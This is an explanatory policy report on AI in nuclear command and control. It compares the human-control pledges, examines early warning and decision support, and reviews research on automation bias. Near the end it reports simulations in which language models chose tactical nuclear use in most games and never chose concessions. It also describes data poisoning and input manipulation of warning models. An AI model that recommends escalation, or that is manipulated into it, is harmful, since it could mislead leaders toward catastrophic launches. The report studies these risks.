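# Do pledges keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions address the real risks?

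## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI and nuclear launch?

Since 2022 most nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, however artificial intelligence (AI) develops. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the best-known promise that year, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle when they met in Lima, Peru.

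The pledges respond to the fear that a government might let software launch nuclear weapons without a person's order. Critics agree that a person should give the order, but they object that AI can shape it well beforehand by reporting an attack, finding enemy forces or recommending a response. The pledges' wording varies considerably, and so does how far they cover those earlier steps.

### From sensor to launch order

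Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state warns, directs and orders its nuclear forces. The details differ between states, and many are secret. In rough outline, early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile in flight. Analysts at a warning centre compare the signals and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. They report to senior commanders, who brief the head of state or whoever else can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers set out the options, most of them prepared long before. If the leader orders a launch, staff turn the order into a coded message, and the crews of silos, submarines and aircraft check the code before they act. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour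 to reach its target, so all of this may have to happen in minutes.

Human control can take more than one form along this chain. Under a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, describes a human "on the loop" as someone who watches a weapon that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. Both terms grew out of the debate over weapons that pick their own targets, and they suit a launch button better than a radar. A warning system produces a report rather than an attack, so it is much less obvious what keeping a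 human in the loop would require.

Computers in NC3 have sorted warning data since the Cold War, mostly by fixed rules. Engineers write down a condition, such as a heat reading above a set level that moves along a missile's likely path, and the computer raises an alarm whenever the data meet it. Even if the rule is bad, an engineer can read it and find out why the alarm went off. In machine learning, the kind of AI at issue today, engineers instead give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its answers match the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. How well the system handles a new case depends on how closely the case resembles the examples, and nobody has examples of a real nuclear missile attack. Large language models, which learn from text, extend the method to tasks such as summarising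 intelligence reports or drafting options for a commander.

### "Informing and executing" against "the decision to use"

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The promise appears in paragraph 5.vii of *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a three-page working paper dated 29 July 2022. The title refers to the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, which also include China and Russia. The three governments call the commitment "consistent with long-standing policy". The paper never mentions AI, and the commitment as worded applies to an old rule-based alarm as much as to a machine-learning model.

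The Lima text is shorter and narrower. According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI, in a separate sentence that does not mention nuclear forces.

Suppose a machine-learning model classifies a set of heat signals as forty incoming missiles, and a president hears this and orders retaliation. Both governments could say that the Lima principle held, because a human made the decision. The 2022 paper also requires human control over the classification and human involvement in it, because it was critical to informing the decision. An officer who compared the model's output with the raw radar data would meet both requirements. An officer who had ten seconds to press "confirm" might also meet them, because the paper sets no standard for "control" or "involvement".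 The paper also covers the coding, sending and checking of the order after the decision, which the Lima sentence doesn't mention.

The complaint that the pledges ignore everything before the order applies to the Lima sentence but not to the 2022 paper, which covers the earlier steps without defining them. Paragraph 5.v of the same paper is relevant to the officer with ten seconds. The three governments say there that they maintain procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and weigh their options, but they do not say how much time is enough.

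### The other texts compared

REAIM (2024), a summit in Seoul on responsible military use of AI, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. The U.S. Congress wrote a policy on AI and nuclear weapons into the annual defence act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). In the table, the British, Russian, French, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani national texts and the two American policy documents come from the Arms Control Association's quotations.

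| Text | Who makes the commitment | Actions it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | United Kingdom | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times | National policy |
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Political statement |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | The same, for starting and for ending nuclear use | National policy |
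| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 states at REAIM, without China or Russia | The same as the working paper | Non-binding invitation to states |
| Lima readout, November 2024 | United States and China, as reported by the White House | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638, defence act for fiscal 2025 | U.S. Congress, for the United States | Execution of the president's decisions, validation of orders, functioning of weapons | Statute, in the form of a policy statement |
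| National report to the NPT conference, 2025 | France | Refers back to the 2022 commitment | Political statement |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems", with ultimate human responsibility | National policy |
| Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Russia | The "field of nuclear weapons", with no actions named | Political statement |
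| National report to the NPT conference, 2026 | United States | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use, "in all cases" | Political statement |
| Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Pakistan | Decisions on nuclear use | Political statement of support |

None of the international texts is a treaty, so a state that broke one would not breach any legal duty under it. The three allies offered their 2022 paper as a source of language that the NPT conference could endorse. But the conference ended without an agreed document after a dispute over Ukraine, so the promise remained a statement by three governments (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

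The United States has kept its broad pledge, which covers informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them, under two presidents. The firmest version is in the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security, which forbids federal agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, notes that agencies can seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements but not from this ban. The framework binds the executive branch only as long as presidents keep it. The Trump administration's 2026 report to the NPT conference is less binding, but its wording is if anything broader. The administration drops the qualifier "actions critical to" and promises a human in the loop for informing the president in all cases.

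Congress took a different approach in Section 1638, which states that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards and names the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It does not include the word "informing". The section opens with the view that AI tools offer opportunities to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, but it also urges care that they not expose strategic forces to new risks. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning. The section provides for no inspector and no penalty. It is the only statute in the table, but its commitment is weaker than that of the non-binding 2022 paper on the steps that most worry critics.

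Russia was late to address the subject. The 2026 report refers to "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, describes this as the first such Russian statement its author knew of. The statement covers what Russia says it already does, and it mentions only "technological progress", not AI. Russia has also resisted more specific terms. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Pakistan supports a principle it calls "meaningful human control" and wants the nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

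China's white paper covers weapons systems in general, and the stated purpose of human control is to prevent unauthorised actions. An AI system that misled an authorised leader would be a different problem. So the Lima sentence remains China's most direct statement on nuclear use and machines among those in the factsheet. The Arms Control Association lists no statements from Israel or North Korea, the other two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

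### China, Seoul and the meetings of 2026

The wider formula has struggled to gain acceptance beyond Washington's allies. In 2023 the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which sets out voluntary guidelines open to any government. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) points out that the original draft contained the sentence on informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the current published version does not. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and favours much tighter rules, but a comparison of the two versions confirms this point.

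The text adopted in Seoul in September 2024 kept the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part, including China, which did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that about 60 governments adopted the text, and that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to reserve nuclear decisions for humans.

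Two months later Xi affirmed the Lima sentence. China may have declined the Seoul document because it objected to "informing", even though it would accept human control of the decision. But the document has twenty paragraphs covering all aspects of military AI, so China could also have declined it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Before Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two presidents could reaffirm the 2024 commitment and perhaps go further. They have since met three times, and the public accounts of those meetings don't mention that they reaffirmed it. The AI item in Beijing was a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed nuclear arms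 control, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found gaps between the two governments' accounts.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed at the White House in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's readout, which referred to preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

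The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November came closest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That ought to cover a nuclear strike, which is surely a major military operation, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks reported by Reuters (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). A human can also be "involved" in an operation without controlling it, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

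### Definitions, verification and the machines behind the human

Even if more states signed the pledges, each government could still decide for itself which actions are "critical" and what counts as "control", so two governments could make the same promise and run quite different warning centres. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations. It also finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the human-in-the-loop principle into practice, though the UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/23, has urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that do so.

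Neither side could verify that the other was keeping its promise. In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States call for arms control treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable", but they do not apply that condition to paragraph 5.vii. Verification was difficult even for missiles, which inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. A promise about how software informs an officer would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because it concerns code and working habits inside some of the most secret facilities a state has.

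The texts also leave open how much a leader may rely on AI when deciding whether to launch. Britain's strategy promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not limit that use. A leader might decide after analysts have compared satellite and radar data themselves, or after one AI model has identified an attack, a second has summarised it and a third has ranked the possible responses, with an officer approving each output. A person gives the order in both cases, and no text in the table clearly rules out the second.

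## How can AI shape a launch decision that a human still makes?

A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons knows only what the warning centre and advisers report, and usually chooses from options that planners have already prepared. Critics of the pledges argue that if software produces more and more of these reports and options, a fault in it can lead a sane, careful leader to order a launch they would have refused with accurate information. That launch would still meet the Lima sentence's requirement that a human make the decision.

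The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* contains an early version of the objection. Under the US modernisation plans it describes, humans might keep final authority while machines assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed the possible responses. *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, also from the Association, notes that humans in the loop have historically verified and analysed information from NC3 systems as well as deciding whether to launch. AI could take over that checking, or leave people less time for it.

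Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes the objection furthest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warns that AI may create "false confidence in the information" on which leaders rely. His warning also applies to systems with no nuclear role. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to draft a paragraph about enemy troop movements, and a colleague copies it into a briefing. By the time the paragraph reaches the president, perhaps nobody in the room knows that a machine wrote it and that they should question it.

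The objection shows that a human order is not enough to prevent a mistaken launch, but it doesn't yet show that AI makes one more likely. AI would do so only if it performed worse than the human analysts or rule-based programs it replaced, which also make mistakes, and the people between the software and the leader failed to catch its errors. Someone who expects AI to halve the errors in a warning centre could therefore accept the objection and still want to use AI there.

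### What nuclear forces already use

In March 2026 Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". According to the passage Kimball quotes, the tools help to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". This is the strongest official evidence that a nuclear command uses AI, but it is too vague to show whether the software sorts, for example, maintenance records or missile tracks.

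A year earlier, Correll's predecessor, Anthony Cotton, was still telling senators that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though indirect use through neighbouring systems was "all but certain". Correll may have been describing a change since then, or only the indirect use that Shanahan expected. The second reading fits better with what Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* in June 2026, that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They mention that work continues on cybersecurity for NC3. They also report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, which is closer to indirect use.

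Vincent Boulanin led a 2020 study at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In SIPRI's announcement of the study, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, he said the question was "not if, but when, how and by whom" states would adopt these advances for nuclear purposes. He added that any answer was speculative because governments disclosed so little. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, SIPRI (2024) distinguished machine learning from the rule-based programs that warning systems have long used. It found machine-learning projects under way in many nuclear-armed states, but judged that none of its examples amounted to a fully operational advanced capability.

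The most recent survey, Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports and lists many weapons only as ones that "may" contain AI. It has firmer evidence that a Chinese state missile company began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. In the United States, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. That is a nuclear use of AI, but it is far removed from a launch order, as is predictive maintenance, one of the areas where Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees real benefits.

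### Early warning

In a warning centre, a machine-learning model would estimate whether satellite and radar readings show a missile. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the main attraction is that a model can recognise patterns faster. Some Chinese experts also expect AI to improve safety. Saalman cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make detection more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

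How much a better detector helps depends on how rare attacks are. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real only about 1% of the time. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

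P(attack, given an alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack that day, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens if AI cuts false alarms tenfold, and what happens if a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 1,000.

| Chance that an alarm is real | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
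| Ordinary day (attack chance 1 in 1,000,000) | About 1% | About 9% |
| Crisis day (attack chance 1 in 1,000) | About 91% | About 99% |

The tenfold improvement removes nine out of ten false alarms, but on an ordinary day about ten in eleven alarms from the better system are still false. An officer who has heard that the new system is ten times as reliable might easily assume that an alarm is probably real, which is an example of the false confidence Shanahan described. Political context affects the likelihood that an alarm is real much more than the new software does. With the same sensors, an alarm is almost certainly a mistake in quiet times and probably real in a crisis.

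The crisis figures also assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, but it may rise. Armies move, missiles leave their bases and conventional rockets may be in the air, so the readings look less like the examples the model learned from. If false alarms rose to one day in 1,000, only about half of the alarms in a crisis would be real.

Nobody could measure these rates reliably in advance. One false alarm in 100,000 days is one in about 270 years, which is too long to wait for a measurement, and engineers have no real nuclear attacks on which to test detection. They can test on simulated attacks, but the results are only as good as the simulation. SIPRI notes that the shortage of real data makes errors more likely when states apply advanced AI to nuclear crises. Some experts it cites expect governments to stay with rule-based systems because the consequences of a failure would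 be severe.

An adversary could also deceive the model, either by corrupting the examples used to train it ("data poisoning") or by feeding the finished system signals designed to be misclassified ("input manipulation"). SIPRI adds that protecting a model against such deception often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat. A nuclear-armed enemy would have little reason to fake its own attack and invite retaliation, but more reason to hide a real one. A third party might fake an attack to start a war between two others.

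Deception can bypass the sensors. Shanahan raises the possibility of fabricated audio or video of a leader making a statement during a crisis. A convincing fake could move officials from the top row of the table to the bottom one, where an ordinary false alarm would look like an attack.

Warning centres guard against false alarms partly by comparing different sensors. If a satellite network and a radar network each had the original invented error rates, and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even on an ordinary day, an alarm from both would be real about 99% of the time. A single AI model that merges the two feeds could give operators a clearer picture, but one flaw in the model could corrupt both feeds. The operator would then see satellite and radar appear to agree, although both readings depended on the same model.

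### Finding missiles and submarines

AI used by another country's intelligence service can also raise the risk of a launch. States hide part of their nuclear forces, known as the second-strike force, on trucks or in submarines so that enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) agencies try to find these weapons. Machine learning suits this work because much of it is searching enormous numbers of satellite images and sonar recordings for a few faint signs.

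A government that believes an enemy can track its hidden weapons may fear losing them in a first strike. It can respond by building more of them, hiding them better, or adopting launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. Under launch on warning, the leader must act on the alarm itself, within minutes, which makes the false alarms in the table much more dangerous. This can happen even if the leader's own NC3 contains no AI.

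Chinese experts described this fear in a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman summarises. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote that Chinese and Russian concern was growing over US technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. They argued that AI could put leaders under pressure to strike first just by weakening the credibility of their ability to retaliate, without destroying it. Americans have a similar worry about their submarines. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman also cites, suggested exploring truck-mounted intercontinental missiles as a supplement, in case AI and better sensors made the submarines easier to find.

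Several governments are working on the technology. SIPRI lists a US Navy system, announced in 2024, that uses commercial machine learning on uncrewed vehicles to detect underwater threats. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are studying how AI could analyze sonar data faster to track Chinese submarines, and China has invested in an uncrewed vehicle for hunting submarines. None of this shows that any state can follow another's whole force continuously, which is roughly what a disarming strike would require.

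Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer conclude in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) that large and varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker who had found the weapons would still need to destroy many hardened and scattered targets. Smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may be more vulnerable. Pimpale (2026), however, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation. Introducing a podcast discussion with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the interviewer Rodriguez says this might happen in ways other than finding the weapons, such as disabling command networks or improving missile defences.

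Whether AI pushes a state towards launch on warning, though, depends more on what the state fears than on what AI can do. Chernavskikh and Palayer think concern about advanced US conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous, is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. They are inferring China's motives, but its November 2025 white paper does list early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building. The paper also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia and the United States have kept forces ready to launch on warning for decades, so AI-assisted tracking could not push them into that posture, but it could make them more reluctant to give it up.

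Better surveillance also has a peaceful use. Chen and Zhu thought it could give governments more credible information about rivals they distrust, and that AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. A satellite image showing that an enemy's missile trucks are still in their garages is reassuring, but it can also be used to target them.

### Summaries, forecasts and options

Decision-support software summarises a situation or proposes options for a person who makes the choice. Chernavskikh and Palayer divide it into descriptive systems that organise information, predictive systems that forecast events and prescriptive systems that recommend actions, though one program can do all three.

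An AI system that only describes a situation can mislead without stating anything false. In a crisis, for example, a language model might reduce 4,000 overnight intelligence reports to one page. The page might mention that an enemy missile brigade has left its base but omit a report that the brigade makes the same move every autumn. An officer could check each sentence against its source and find no error. To notice the omission, the officer would have to read a large share of the reports, which is the work the software was meant to save.

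Software can forecast well where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines it. It is harder to forecast whether a rival government intends to attack or is only making a threat, because that depends on thoughts that no sensor records. Chernavskikh and Palayer call the first kind of problem a puzzle and the second a mystery, and say AI is good at the first but not the second. Both kinds of forecast can appear on the same screen in the same format, which can make them look equally reliable.

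When software recommends actions, the order and wording of the list may matter as much as its contents. Kimball warns that a president with little time could receive a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses devised by algorithms. The president could choose any of them, but might never hear of an option the software had discarded, such as waiting for the next radar report. Human staff also discard options before a briefing, but the president can ask them why. The operators of a complex model may not be able to work out why it discarded an option.

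Some experimental evidence suggests that AI recommendations could lean towards escalation. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. The models' opacity made it hard to establish why. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones behave. But improvement doesn't remove the difficulty, because staff have less reason to question a model that is usually right and may be out of practice when it is wrong.

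The benefit commanders claim most often is speed. Whether speed helps depends on how the saved time is used. If software cut the analysis of a missile warning from six minutes to two (again, invented figures), the president could have four more minutes to think, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline. A conventional war before any nuclear launch has no such fixed deadline. Each side can use the saved time to act sooner, which forces the other to respond sooner, and both may end up with less time to deliberate than before. Chatham House reports a related concern that people who use existing military AI to select targets may lack the time and autonomy to assess its recommendations.

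Documented military use of AI for decision support is much broader than documented nuclear use. According to Saalman, the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI in December 2024 for 15 kinds of task, including command and control. SIPRI mentions reports that China has used a commercial language model to improve combat simulations and support decisions. None of these examples shows a leader receiving nuclear options ranked by AI, so for now Kimball's menu is a warning about where the technology could lead.

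### Conventional systems with nuclear connections

Many military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. US early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this problem "entanglement" and analysed it in an article for *International Security*.

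*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes two ways a conventional war could turn nuclear. The first is "misinterpreted warning", in which, for example, China might attack a US warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get past US defences, and Washington might conclude that China was blinding it before a nuclear strike. The second is the "damage-limitation window", in which US leaders might fear that attacks on their command systems would soon end any chance of destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, and so feel pressure to act early. Acton doubts that such a pre-emptive attack would work against China or Russia, but leaders under pressure might not share those doubts.

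Both mechanisms can occur without AI, but Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI could make them more likely, because a commander who expects an attack on a shared system to succeed has more reason to order it. They give the example of a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system, which the victim mistakes for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Targeting software could also contribute. A program that ranks targets by their value in a conventional battle might put a radar near the top without any information about the radar's nuclear role. A human could then approve the strike, complying with every pledge about nuclear weapons, and still set off a nuclear crisis on the other side.

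Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukrainian forces used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The episode is evidence that AI-enabled conventional weapons can strike nuclear forces, and that a nuclear-armed state can suffer such an attack without escalating to nuclear use.

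US commanders see advantages in integrating conventional and nuclear systems more closely. In October 2024 Cotton said that superiority in AI would make this integration more effective and so strengthen deterrence. Kimball objects that a cyberattack on a shared network could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and that a misconfigured program meant for conventional operations could cause accidental nuclear use. Accidental use is the more speculative danger, since the software would have to get past the codes and crews that guard a launch.

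The first is harder to dismiss, because Acton had already pointed out that a state could mistake cyber espionage for a destructive attack. An AI tool that guards NC3 against intruders, the one nuclear use that Scharre and Depp specifically mention, might catch more of them. But it would have to tell spies from saboteurs with few real examples of sabotage to learn from. Its alerts would also be as sensitive to context as a missile alarm. In peacetime, an intruder in a warning network is probably there to steal information, but during a war officials may be much quicker to assume that the intruder is trying to switch the network off.

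## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who must approve a warning or a target protects against a software error only if they notice it and are willing to reject the output. Some military crews have done this, but others have not. Researchers have begun to measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine.

### Petrov, Patriot and the Vincennes

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, when it reported incoming US missiles. Tensions were high. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he doubted this one. The system showed just five missiles, which seemed too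 few for the start of a nuclear war. He also did not entirely trust the newly installed system, and ground radars had still found nothing minutes later.

Petrov judged the alarm false. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he reported a malfunction, but according to an account held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he decided not to notify his superiors. He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when any real missiles would have landed.

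A better warning system might have given Petrov less reason to doubt the alarm. He would have trusted software with years of good results more than he trusted Oko, and a model that merged satellite and radar data might have hidden from him that the radars had detected nothing. It was also partly luck that the false alarm showed so few missiles, because the same fault could have produced 500.

The operators of US Patriot air-defence batteries did worse in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents during the opening phase of the Iraq war, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and technical failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They add that the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Humans were in the loop both times, but Depp and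 Scharre conclude that the operators did not fully understand their system and so did not effectively control it. They also think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then spot the moment it fails.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is right, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

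### Experiments with wrong advice

Famous cases can't show how common either mistake is. Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the question in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. After five practice rounds, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, and repeated this for ten aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

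Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see a familiar pattern in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI more than error. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

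Soldiers might behave differently. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Those estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more common in between.

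The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias, is probably too high. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 1,592 is close to the expected number of all trials with AI advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in any round, that number would be about 1,560. The "rejections" therefore seem to include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the 8.3% and 18.2% are too low, because they also include people whose first answer was already wrong and who could not switch to it.

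The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when it had not (4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets knew, but in this experiment the thoroughly tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. Officers in a warning centre will presumably also hear that their software has passed extensive tests, and they have no real attacks to check it against.

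A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the aircraft again. The researchers left the harder rounds out of their error analysis because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice. A president told that forty missiles are on the way is in much the same position as a participant in those rounds. Participants could also change an answer only after the adviser had made a recommendation, so the experiment could not show whether people notice when a machine wrongly gives no warning, or when a summary leaves out the one report that matters.

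Some evidence suggests that nuclear specialists are suspicious of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which players discounted information from AI tools and trusted human sources more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that awareness of AI's risks could make decision-makers more careful about using algorithms in early warning. Suspicion is useful when the machine is wrong, but the Vincennes crew was too suspicious. Suspicion may also fade as people get used to a system that works.

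### Crisis exercises, with and without people

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two exercises that CSIS ran in early 2023. In them, 29 officials, each with at least ten years in national security, advised a fictional nuclear-armed state as its rival escalated from a territorial dispute to strikes on early-warning radars. The organisers scripted the rival's moves. They told one group how much AI the rival used and left the other uncertain.

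The two groups did not differ significantly in their first responses to the crisis or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, the players who were uncertain about the rival's AI chose significantly stronger conventional strikes. With so few players, the exercises could easily have missed other differences. They also provide almost no evidence on whether people catch a machine's errors, because the AI belonged to the rival and nobody gave the players faulty advice to accept or reject.

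Researchers have tested language models in nuclear crises much more often than they have tested the people who might use them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because the game's random accidents turned a lesser move into a full exchange. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

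Time pressure seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, though Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not fully explain the difference. If an advisory system behaved like this, its recommendations would become more extreme just when the leader had the least time to question them.

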